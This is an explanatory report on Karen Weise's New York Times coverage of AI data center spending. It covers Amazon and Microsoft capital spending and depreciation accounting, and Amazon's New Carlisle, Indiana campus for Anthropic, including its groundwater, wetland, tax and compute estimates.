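# Karen Weise's reporting on AI data centers and capital spending at Amazon and Microsoft

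## Karen Weise's beat and how data center spending appears in company accounts

Karen Weise, the Seattle technology correspondent of The New York Times, covers Amazon and Microsoft. The two companies own Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, cloud services that rent computing power to other businesses over the internet. Both have spent heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) since OpenAI released its ChatGPT chatbot in late 2022. Weise has followed that spending through the companies' accounts, at a construction site in Indiana and among the people who finance part of it.

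A data center is a building or group of buildings that holds computers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI developers use these computers for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which runs the model each time somebody uses it. S&P Global (2026) described inference as the more likely source of revenue in the long run. Both training and inference need specialized chips. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told The Ringer (2026) that chips make up a little more than half the cost of a data center.

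### Weise's career and her evidence

Weise came to the subject from business journalism. According to her hiring announcement, which Talking Biz News reposted, she covered technology in Seattle for several years for Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Businessweek, after writing about policy, consumer finance and housing for the magazine in New York. Before that, she interned at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, worked in public radio in southern California and was briefly a management consultant. Pui-Wing Tam, the Times editor who wrote the announcement, highlighted Weise's 2015 article on Gravity Payments, a Seattle card processor whose chief executive had won praise for setting a $70,000 minimum salary. Weise reported that much of the company's story about itself did not hold up, and the article won an award from SABEW, an association of business journalists.

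Data centers are only part of Weise's beat. *Karen Weise*, her entry in Prowly's database of journalists, lists 2025 articles on layoffs at Microsoft, Amazon warehouse workers who had lost their work authorization, a video game union's first contract, and both companies' quarterly results.

Those results, and the calls that executives hold with investors afterwards, supply most of the dollar figures in her AI coverage. In The New York Times' *A.I. Spending Sets a Record, With No End in Sight* (2026), Weise used Amazon's results to report that the company had spent $43 billion on capital expenditures in three months. The same article quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said that Google's cloud revenue "would have been higher" if it had been able to meet demand. Pichai's claim deserves less trust than Amazon's figure, which comes from its financial statements, because it is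 a counterfactual that he offered to shareholders whose money he was spending.

Reporting from the site turns up facts that executives have little reason to mention on an investor call. *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI* (2025), by Weise and Cade Metz, combines a visit to Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the terms of its tax breaks and the company's permit application to pump 2.2 million gallons of groundwater an hour for 730 days. The application shows what Amazon wanted permission to do, which may be more than it did, but other reporters can look it up.

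The same article gives the size of the campus as 2.2 gigawatts. A gigawatt is one billion watts and measures the rate at which a site draws electricity. A site that drew 2.2 gigawatts continuously would use about 19 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. Weise and Metz compared the campus with a million homes, and Weise's 2026 article compared 10 gigawatts with more than four million. These comparisons work out to 2.2 kilowatts and a little under 2.5 kilowatts per home, so they are roughly consistent but too approximate to use in calculations.

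Weise relies on interviews to report on deals that companies do not explain in public. For *How tech's biggest companies are offloading the risks of the AI boom* (2025), she and Eli Tan spoke to an accounting professor, a private lender, stock analysts and two anonymous sources involved in financing a Meta data center. The anonymous sources said Meta had given its backers more protection than future deals of this kind may require. Readers cannot check this claim and have to rely on the reporters' judgment that the sources were in a position to know.

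Weise reports facts and other people's interpretations of them, and does not publish forecasts or valuations of her own. A warning from the accounting professor in one of her articles is therefore evidence of that professor's opinion. Some opinions are harder to attribute. Her 2026 article contains the sentence "Betting so much on OpenAI and Anthropic is a gamble", with no name attached, directly before a sentence that paraphrases a fund manager. It could be his view or the newspaper's summary of several analysts. The article also discloses that her employer, The New York Times, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, one of the two companies she covers, for copyright infringement. OpenAI and Microsoft deny the claims.

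Weise does not appear to have discussed this coverage in any interview, podcast or post, so any account of how she chose her subjects or what she thinks of the spending would be a guess.

### From cash to profit

Much of her coverage depends on how companies account for capital spending. Capital spending, also called capital expenditure or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and chips. When Amazon pays a supplier for chips, its cash falls at once, but its profit does not fall by that amount because it has exchanged one asset for another. Amazon records the chips on its balance sheet at cost, then deducts a share of that cost, called depreciation, from its profit in each year of the chips' expected life.

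If a company spends $20 billion on chips that it expects to last five years and $10 billion on buildings that it expects to last 15, its annual depreciation is $4 billion for the chips and about $0.67 billion for the buildings. In the first year, the company spends $30 billion in cash, but this reduces its profit by less than $4.7 billion.

Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending, so the whole $30 billion reduces it in the year of payment. Profit and free cash flow can therefore move in opposite directions for several years, as in the invented example below. A company with a steady older business buys one $30 billion batch of chips and buildings in the first year, two in the second and none in the third. Each batch brings in $8 billion of cash a year after running costs. The figures are in billions of dollars and leave out taxes and interest.

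| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 50 | 58 | 74 | 74 |
| Capital spending | 10 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Free cash flow | 40 | 18 | 4 | 64 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 14.7 | 24 | 24 |
| Operating profit | 40 | 43.3 | 50 | 50 |

Profit rises from $40 billion to $50 billion while free cash flow falls almost to zero. Cash flow rises sharply once the company stops buying, but depreciation stays at $24 billion in the third year regardless of customer demand. If each batch earned $3 billion instead of $8 billion, operating profit that year would be $35 billion, less than before the company bought anything.

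Amazon's recent accounts follow the same pattern. Operating income, its profit before interest, taxes and investment gains, rose from $68.6 billion in 2024 to $80.0 billion in 2025, while free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. The gap between the two has since widened. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) announced operating income of $28.1 billion and a record operating margin. Over the twelve months to the end of that quarter, operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash and free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). The difference implies net purchases of property and equipment of about $211 billion. Amazon attributed the increase in this spending mainly to AI, but the total also covers other things. Its $220 billion plan for 2026 includes robots and satellites,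 as D'Innocenzio (2026) noted for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

Microsoft's accounts show a milder version of this pattern, in which profit rises while the cash left after capital spending falls. In the year to June 2026, its operating income rose from $128.5 billion to $155.2 billion. Its operations produced $182.9 billion of cash, of which it spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment. That left about $67.0 billion, down from $71.6 billion a year earlier. "Depreciation, amortization, and other" in its cash flow statement came to $38.5 billion, a third of that year's spending on property and equipment.

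That ratio is a reason to read headlines about profit with care. In 2025 the Times ran a results story by Weise under the title "Microsoft Backs Up A.I. Spending With $27.2 Billion Quarterly Profit". The profit showed that Microsoft could afford to build, but it is weak evidence that the newest data centers pay for themselves, because most of their cost had not yet reached the income statement. Depreciation had not even begun on some of it, since companies start depreciating a building when it is ready for use. At the end of 2025, Amazon (2026) carried $71.7 billion of construction in progress, up from $46.6 billion a year before.

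Net income, the figure at the bottom of the income statement, is an even worse guide. Amazon's net income fell slightly to $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even as operating income reached $28.1 billion. It fell because the year-earlier quarter had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on investments in Anthropic, an AI developer and Amazon customer.

### How long a chip lasts

Depreciation depends on managers' estimate of how long an asset will last. If the company in the example expected its $20 billion of chips to last six years instead of five, the yearly charge would drop from $4 billion to $3.33 billion and profit would rise by the difference, with no change in cash. If the chips became worthless after three years on the five-year schedule, the company would have charged $12 billion and would have to write off the remaining $8 billion.

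Amazon lengthened the expected life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024, then cut it back to five for a subset of servers and networking equipment a year later. The company's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI, and put the effect at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation and amortization in 2025. Microsoft uses a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

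Buildings reduce yearly profit less because they last much longer. Amazon depreciates its buildings over up to 40 years. Over 40 years, the $10 billion of buildings in the example would cost $0.25 billion a year. Microsoft used a maximum of 15 years until the summer of 2026.

### Owning and renting

A company that rents computing power usually reports the rent as an operating expense, which it deducts from profit in the period the rent covers. If the company in the example rented the same capacity for $7 billion a year on a five-year contract, it would spend $7 billion in cash in the first year instead of $30 billion, and would have no capital spending. Its profit would be lower than an owner's, because $7 billion of rent is more than $4.67 billion of depreciation. Over five years it would pay $35 billion and own nothing at the end, whereas the owner would have paid $30 billion, plus running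 costs, and would still have buildings with two thirds of their book value left.

Shorter rental deals appeal to big companies because the renter can leave. Weise and Tan reported that such deals also let the companies show computing power as a day-to-day expense rather than as a long-term investment, "which can spook investors."

Their description is right for many contracts but simplifies the rules. US accounting standards divide leases into finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Of the two, Microsoft includes only finance leases in the capital expenditures it announces. Under one test, a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life, commonly 75 percent or more, is a finance lease.

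A change in the expected life of a building can change reported capital spending. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reported that in July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate for data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, which is presumably why Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that more of the company's future leases would be operating leases. She expected little effect on profit, but the effect on capital spending was larger. In April, Weise had reported that Microsoft's forecast for calendar 2026 was about $190 billion. In July, Hood put it at about $175 billion. *Microsoft*, an investment newsletter by techstock01, quotes her as saying that the company's plans were the same apart from the accounting change. The $15 billion difference was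 therefore not a cut in planned spending.

Operating leases also appear in the accounts. Microsoft's balance sheet for June 2026 includes $24.2 billion of assets that it uses under them. It leaves out leases that Microsoft has signed but that have not yet begun. These came to $329.1 billion on the same date, mostly for data centers, with start dates running into Microsoft's 2033 fiscal year. All the property and equipment on the balance sheet came to $313.1 billion after depreciation. The comparison is rough, since the lease figure covers commitments that stretch many years ahead, but it suggests how much a reader would miss by following capital spending alone.

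## How Amazon turned Indiana farmland into a data center campus for Anthropic

Amazon has put some of its capital spending into 1,200 acres of former corn and soybean fields outside New Carlisle, Indiana, about 15 miles west of South Bend. Weise and Metz, who visited in June 2025, traced the choice of site to early 2023, when Amazon was asking electric utilities where it could build data centers for AI, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested farmland that had recently become an industrial zone. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May 2023, and Amazon owned the land by early 2024.

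In April 2024 the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2024), the state's business agency, announced that Amazon would invest $11 billion and create at least 1,000 jobs. It was the largest capital investment ever announced in Indiana.

Fourteen months later, Weise and Metz found seven finished data centers, each larger than a football stadium. Bulldozers were preparing the ground for an eighth, a parking lot was due to become the ninth, and Amazon planned around 30. Satellite images suggest that more had been built. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a running estimate of the site's size by the research group Epoch AI, dates the first land clearing to February 2024, so the article's "empty cornfield" of a year earlier is a little imprecise. It also records a finished roof on building 11 by May 10, 2025. The count of seven fits the northern part of the campus, where the *Amazon* listings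 in Baxtel, a data center directory, show nine buildings in all. The reporters seem to have left out a second group of nine further south, where construction was already well along.

### One customer and its chip

The campus is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's group of linked data centers for Anthropic. Weise and Metz reported that the project would also include sites in Mississippi and possibly North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then, and it rents the computing power to the company. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, told the reporters that having so much computing power in one place would let the company train a single AI system on it.

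The chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015. A year later, Annapurna began developing Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, at a lab in Austin, Texas, but the chip had few users. Annapurna worked with Anthropic's engineers to develop Trainium 2, the chip used at New Carlisle. Each Trainium 2 combines two computing tiles with four stacks of fast memory, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

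Trainium 2 is less powerful than the latest chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, so Amazon compensates by putting about twice as many chips in each building. Because the chips are smaller, Amazon can cool them with air. Air handlers the size of cargo containers draw in outside air, which the site first cools with municipal water in hot months. Google, Microsoft and Meta pack in more powerful chips and use more energy to cool them. Amazon can use the electricity it saves on cooling to run more chips.

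Baxtel gives the site a power usage effectiveness of 1.14, which means that for every 100 watts reaching the computers, another 14 go to cooling and other overhead. That overhead is low, but it supports only part of Amazon's claim that the design yields more computing power from the same electricity, because computation per watt also depends on how efficient the chips are. Weise and Metz offer no independent measurement to support the claim.

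They also wrote that Anthropic "aims to create an AI system that matches the human brain." This is their wording, not a quotation from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal differently. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He was describing what a system could do with many copies working at once, and did not claim that it would resemble a brain. The newspaper's wording is vaguer and, if anything, less ambitious.

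### The demand for electricity

AEP told regulators that large new data centers would raise the peak power it must supply in Indiana from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts by around 2030. Weise and Metz attributed about half of the increase to Amazon's campus, which is consistent with AEP's figures, since the campus's 2.2 gigawatts would be 52 percent of a 4.2-gigawatt increase.

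The article's comparison with a million homes is less accurate. At full load, the campus would use about 19,300 kilowatt-hours a year for each of those homes. An average American home uses about 10,500, so the same electricity would supply about 1.8 million homes. The million figure would be right if the campus ran on average at a little over half of its maximum load, but the article does not state that assumption. The figure is more likely a utility's rule of thumb.

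Later evidence supports the figure of 2.2 gigawatts for the finished campus. Epoch AI expects the computers to need 1,925 megawatts once all 32 buildings are running, and adding Baxtel's 14 percent for overheads gives almost exactly 2.2 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, an air permit for the last 14 buildings points to a slightly higher total of 2.3 gigawatts.

### The dry wells

Amazon had to pump water out of the wet ground, a process called dewatering, before it could bury cables and pipes. At the full rate in the permit application that Weise and Metz cited, it could have removed 53 million gallons a day, or 38.5 billion over the 730 days. They gave no figure for cooling more precise than "millions of gallons" a year. ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center* reported that Amazon's representatives told a county advisory board in October 2026 to expect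 less water use than first planned. Construction therefore probably placed the heaviest demand on local groundwater.

Before the data centers opened, nearby homeowners and farmers found their wells and ponds drying up, the local public radio station WVPE reported in *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025). Patsy Bode, 65, was selling her home of 20 years because her well had run dry and she could not afford to drill another. Amazon's project was not the only possible cause, since General Motors and Samsung were building a battery plant nearby. The Indiana Department of Natural Resources examined three wells east of New Carlisle, close to both sites, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025).

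The department eventually blamed the well failures on other causes. It told the local television station ABC57, for its late 2025 investigation *Silicon Prairie*, that groundwater was at historically normal levels, that summer drought was a factor, and that the failed wells were shallow ones, which fail more easily than drilled wells. Holly Lawson, the department's communications director, said studies had found that the large withdrawals were not responsible, but the department did not give the station those studies despite repeated requests.

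That explanation has gaps. If groundwater levels were normal, as ABC57 pointed out, it is hard to see how drought emptied the wells. Shallow wells are vulnerable to any drop in the water table, so their depth does not rule out pumping as the cause. One couple, Ed and Yvette Van Lue, traced their problems to December 2024, months before the drought of summer 2025. Alan Hamlet, a hydrologist at the University of Notre Dame, blamed drought and pumping together.

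Hamlet's view seems more plausible, but nobody outside the department can settle the question without pumping records and water levels from the same months. The answer matters financially because, under Indiana law, homeowners may be entitled to another water supply if the state confirms that a large withdrawal harmed their well.

### The wetland

Weise and Metz reported that the final number of buildings would depend in part on whether Amazon got permission to build on a 10-acre wetland in the middle of the complex. Amazon described the wetland as small, shallow and not a major nature preserve. Dan Caruso, a retired mail carrier, showed the reporters the mound of earth that he expected Amazon to push onto it.

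Amazon had applied to the state in January 2025, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026). More than 100 people came to a hearing that April. The first plan would have destroyed about 10 acres of wetland, and Amazon proposed to compensate by buying credits from a state program that restores wetlands elsewhere. The Hoosier Environmental Council objected in *Wetland loss and data center clash at IDEM public hearing* (2025) that the program was failing to replace what developers destroyed.

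Then it emerged that a contractor had already damaged nearly an acre of wetland without permission. ABC57's *Citation for New Carlisle's Amazon data center raises environmental concerns* reported that the department ordered Amazon to stop all activity in state waters and that Amazon withdrew its application. Amazon had raised the problem itself. Its representative said the company had not known what the contractor, Walbridge, had done, according to Construction Owners' *IDEM halts Amazon data center work over wetlands violation*. ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands in New Carlisle* dates the damage to the summer of 2024, but Amazon's new application dates it to 2025.

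The new application, which the state published in May 2026, is considerably smaller:

| | Amazon's revised proposal |
|---|---|
| Wetland permanently filled | 4.94 acres |
| Stream permanently affected | 3,986 feet |
| New wetland on the site | 10.2 acres |
| Existing wetland preserved | 4.82 acres |
| Stream credits purchased | 4,784 feet |

The 4.94 acres include 0.43 acres that the contractor had already graded. Amazon would create two acres of wetland for each of the 4.94 acres, plus 30 percent, and restore the other half acre of damaged ground. According to the department's notice, the project changed after talks with its staff and comments at the 2025 hearing. The opposition won some changes, since Amazon now wants to fill about half as much wetland and would build the replacement on the site.

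It did not satisfy the opponents, who argued at a second hearing in July 2026 that the state should not reward unauthorized damage with a permit. The Hoosier Environmental Council's *Amazon's data center on Grand Kankakee Marsh* (2026) argues more broadly that the site is a remnant of a marsh that once covered more than 500,000 acres, and that counting only the wet patches understates the loss. A federal flood map puts nearly a third of this part of the campus in a high-risk zone. But much of the land is drained farmland, so the case for treating all of it as wetland rests more on its past than on what Amazon would destroy now.

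Amazon needs permits from both the state and the US Army Corps of Engineers for what the council calls Amazon's third New Carlisle campus, presumably most or all of the last 14 buildings. Neither had decided by August 5, 2026, according to the council, and no ruling appears to have followed.

### What is running and what it cost

The seven northern buildings are in service. AWS had announced the opening of Project Rainier by the end of October 2025, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). It is less clear how many other buildings are running. Epoch AI counts 18 operational buildings, but it infers most of the dates from satellite images, using the rule of thumb that a building opens about five months after its roof is finished. Baxtel, citing AWS, reports that only seven buildings, all northern, were operational as of November 2026, with two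 more due in the first half of 2027. All nine southern buildings were complete, with eight due to start within weeks and the ninth in early 2027.

Baxtel's account is the better guide if it relays Amazon's information correctly, because Amazon knows when it switches on a building. In that case, Epoch AI's dates for some southern buildings were almost a year too early. Epoch AI's forecast that the remaining 14 buildings will open in March 2028 is also doubtful, because it is based on foundations visible in May 2026, yet the same page describes the land as bare on June 3.

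This uncertainty also affects the cost. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the campus's capital cost is $39.3 billion, rising to $72.9 billion with all 32 buildings. The estimate works out to about $38 million per megawatt of computing power at every stage of its timeline, so Epoch AI appears to have multiplied capacity by a standard price rather than tracked what Amazon has paid. The same method gives $15.1 billion for the seven buildings that AWS had confirmed were running. Whether Amazon has spent the other $24 billion depends on how many chips it has installed in the other buildings.

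In its tax deal, Amazon promised to spend $11 billion on 16 buildings. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 16 at $34.5 billion, probably mainly because its estimate includes chips and Amazon's figure largely excludes them. If chips are a little more than half the cost of a data center, as Kedrosky said, the estimate without them is roughly $16 billion, still well above $11 billion. Local news reports were still calling New Carlisle an $11 billion data center in June 2026.

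Weise and Metz cited an estimate from the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental advocacy group, that the state's 50-year sales tax break could save Amazon about $4 billion. County breaks on property and technology taxes could save it another $4 billion over 35 years. Together the breaks would come to $8 million for each of the 1,000 promised jobs, though that total is spread over decades and is not all lost revenue, since Amazon would never have owed some of the tax if it had built elsewhere.

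The sales tax figure could be too low. If the exemption covers chips, Amazon would save $1.4 billion on $20 billion of them at Indiana's 7 percent rate. It will also have to replace the chips several times in 50 years. On the benefits side, WVPE's *Amazon touts jobs as public continues to sour on data centers* (2026) reported that 58 trainees had completed a one-year program at the campus. The two Amazon offered for interviews had no technical background.

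In November 2025, Amazon announced another $15 billion for data centers in northern Indiana, with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity and 1,100 jobs. The money is for new sites and comes on top of the $11 billion, according to Harlow in *Amazon Plans to Invest $15B to Build New Data Center Campuses*. The $15 billion is only about $6 million per megawatt, so it almost certainly leaves out the chips too.

The power agreement addresses a common worry that other customers will pay for the grid that data centers need. Amazon agreed with the utility NIPSCO to pay for any new power plants, lines and equipment that the project requires, according to ABC57's *Amazon to invest additional $15B in Northern Indiana to build data centers*. NIPSCO, which has an interest in the deal, estimates that its existing customers will save about $1 billion over 15 years.

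In June 2026, Jasper County's commissioners unanimously approved a new $7 billion Amazon data center campus on 304 acres at Wheatfield, and the company had broken ground by mid-November, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026).

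## What the campus shows about how much computing frontier AI uses

Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its work with Amazon on chips and data centers, told Weise and Metz that with so many chips in one place, "if you want to do one big run, you can do it." A run is a single training job, which can last for months. Brown was describing an option, and neither company appears to have announced a run that used the whole campus.

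### Why location matters for training

Developers split a large training run among thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's numerical settings should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes so that the copies stay identical. A run repeats this process many thousands of times. Because the fastest groups have to wait for the slowest, a poor connection leaves expensive chips idle.

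Amazon designed the hardware to limit that waiting. According to Amazon, high-speed cables join 64 Trainium 2 chips into a unit called an UltraServer, and a second network connects these units within and between buildings. Amazon's Mississippi data centers are roughly 650 miles from New Carlisle. A signal in optical fiber takes about five thousandths of a second to travel that far, several hundred times longer than it takes to cross the campus. Long-distance links also usually carry less data.

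Inference is less sensitive to distance between sites because a small group of chips can run a copy of the model, and one user's request does not depend on another's.

Four months after Brown's remark appeared, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, for the news site Semafor, that Project Rainier spanned Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Most of its chips were running inference for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic reportedly used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customer demand rose. Albergotti attributed the locations to an unnamed person and gave no source for the split between inference and training. If that split is right, Anthropic was using Rainier mainly to serve customers that autumn.

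That seems to conflict with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts most of Anthropic's 2025 computing costs under research and training. Both could be true, since New Carlisle opened only in the middle of that year and Anthropic also trains on chips from Google and Nvidia. Research also includes many small experiments, which at OpenAI used more computing in 2024 than the final training runs did, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A chip assigned to "training" may therefore be running small experiments rather than contributing to one large training run.

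### Half a million chips or a million

Published counts of Rainier's chips differ by a factor of two, mostly because some cover only the Indiana campus and others cover all the Trainium 2 chips that Anthropic uses through Amazon. In October 2025, AWS's chief executive said Indiana had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips, which is consistent with the seven northern buildings. The one million figure is the wider count. Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium 2 chips to train and serve Claude. By early 2026, Amazon had deployed 1.4 million for all its customers.

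Amazon's announcement made the two easy to confuse. The summary at the top says Claude is on more than a million chips "now", while the text below says it is expected to reach that number by the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) applied the million-chip figure to the Indiana campus alone, and Albergotti applied it to Rainier as a whole.

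The technical figures in Albergotti's article match the larger count. Ron Diamant, the chief architect of Trainium, told him the potential computing power was 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10^21 operations a second. A million Trainium 2 chips running at peak speed would reach that total, but half a million would not.

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 700,000 of the chips at the end of 2025. Its estimate for a large Mississippi site implies roughly another 300,000, if that site uses only Trainium 2. The total of about a million would leave few for Pennsylvania, but the estimates are imprecise enough that some chips could be there.

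### How Epoch AI estimates the computing

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one unit as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that chips can process quickly. Trainium 2 peaks at about 1.3 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so each chip counts as roughly two thirds of an H100.

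In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. It projects that the campus will have 1,746,000 H100-equivalents and 1,925 megawatts in early 2028.

At many sites, Epoch AI estimates power by counting cooling fans in satellite images. That does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI combines satellite images, which show when roofs and generators appear, with regulatory filings, press reports and estimates of how much computing the chips deliver per watt.

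The result depends mostly on the number of buildings. Each of the first 16 adds about 57 megawatts, at roughly 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The next two add more than 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have assumed newer chips there, although it describes the site as using Trainium 2. It explicitly assumes Trainium 3 for the 14 buildings still to come, so projected computing more than doubles while power rises by 86 percent.

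Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The larger doubt is whether all 18 buildings are running. If Baxtel's directory is right that only seven were operating in November 2026, Epoch AI's figures for those seven give 300,000 H100-equivalents and 398 megawatts.

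### How quickly the site could reach a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and that a run achieves 40 percent of the peak, a share known as utilization. The whole site would then perform:

818,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 operations a second

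At that rate it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight and a half hours. In 90 days it would perform about 2.5 × 10^27, or about 250 times the threshold.

The calculation uses a chip speed of 10^15 operations per second, about half the speed in Epoch AI's definition. This is the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would halve the time. The calculation also assumes that utilization is 40 percent and that every chip works on one run without interruption. The table varies these assumptions. Its last row is a hypothetical version of the evening training that Albergotti described, with a quarter of the chips working eight hours a night.

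| Case | Time to reach 10^25 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 16-bit | 8.5 hours | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Whole site, 8-bit | 4.3 hours | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| Seven buildings only, 16-bit | 23 hours | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Projected site in 2028, 16-bit | 4 hours | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| A quarter of the chips at night, 16-bit | Fifth night | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The site passes the threshold within a week in every case, so the threshold is a poor measure of what Anthropic does there. The 90-day totals are more informative, and they vary about 25-fold, depending mainly on how much of the site one run uses. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of its time, on 16,000 H100s in 2024. New Carlisle would have the equivalent of about 50 times as many.

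### From spending to computing

The capital spending that Weise reports is related to how much computing frontier AI uses, but several factors keep it from being a direct measure.

Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 covers warehouses, satellites and ordinary cloud services as well as AI computing. At Epoch AI's standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full sum would buy 5.8 gigawatts of AI computing. In an April agreement, Amazon promised Anthropic nearly one gigawatt by the end of the year. Other AI customers and buildings that will open later account for part of the difference.

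Chips that a company has bought may also be waiting for installation or in use for other work. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were running. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million, or a third of the total Google owned. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips. Meta probably used roughly half of its running chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

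Epoch AI estimates that running data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, which would be about 620 to 830 megawatts at New Carlisle if all 18 buildings were on.

A developer's spending on computing should be a better guide to how much it uses than its supplier's capital spending, which also covers warehouses, but prices vary too much to convert dollars directly into computing capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. If each dollar had bought as much computing for Anthropic as for OpenAI, Anthropic would have ended the year with about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 1.19 million, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Anthropic may have paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or added much of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI's estimate may also be off, because it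 relies on a figure for Anthropic's power capacity from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors.

### Anthropic's other suppliers and the largest rival sites

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle supplied about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since added suppliers quickly. Epoch AI lists it as a user of two Amazon sites in Mississippi and a site run by the smaller cloud company Fluidstack. It also lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns. Anthropic expects several gigawatts of Google's AI chips to start arriving in 2027, but in April 2026 it still called Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner (Anthropic, 2026).

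Under some of these deals, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026, Fortune) reports that deals with SpaceX could add up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic also plans to lease data centers that partners will run for it, which would reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it.

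These sums can't be used to rank the suppliers by how much computing they provide, because the deals cover different lengths of time. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon spread more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, while the SpaceX deals run for less than four years.

New Carlisle ranks first by power among individual sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but probably not by computing. The computing figures for the two rival sites below are projections Epoch AI made earlier in the year.

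| Site | Users | Computing equipment, November 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.0 million |

Epoch AI also projected about 1.0 million for Meta's Prometheus site by October. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to overtake New Carlisle on power too by 2028, with 2,263 megawatts.

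The rivals get more computing from less power because they use newer Nvidia chips. Nvidia's GB200 systems deliver about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with about 750 for Trainium 2, according to Epoch AI. Lighter cooling does not close the gap, though it is part of the basis for Amazon's claim to get more computing from the same electricity. If a site with Nvidia's chips used 40 percent extra power for cooling and other overhead, and New Carlisle used only 14 percent, the Nvidia site would still get about 30 percent more computing from the same electricity. The comparison uses theoretical peak speeds and an estimate of Trainium 2's power use, which Amazon has not published, so the real gap could be smaller.

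## Why investors worry about the returns, and who carries the risk

A data center pays for itself only if customers keep renting its computers for years. Investors in Amazon and Microsoft have doubted that customers will. Microsoft and Meta have looked for ways to add computing power without carrying the whole cost.

### How the spending grew

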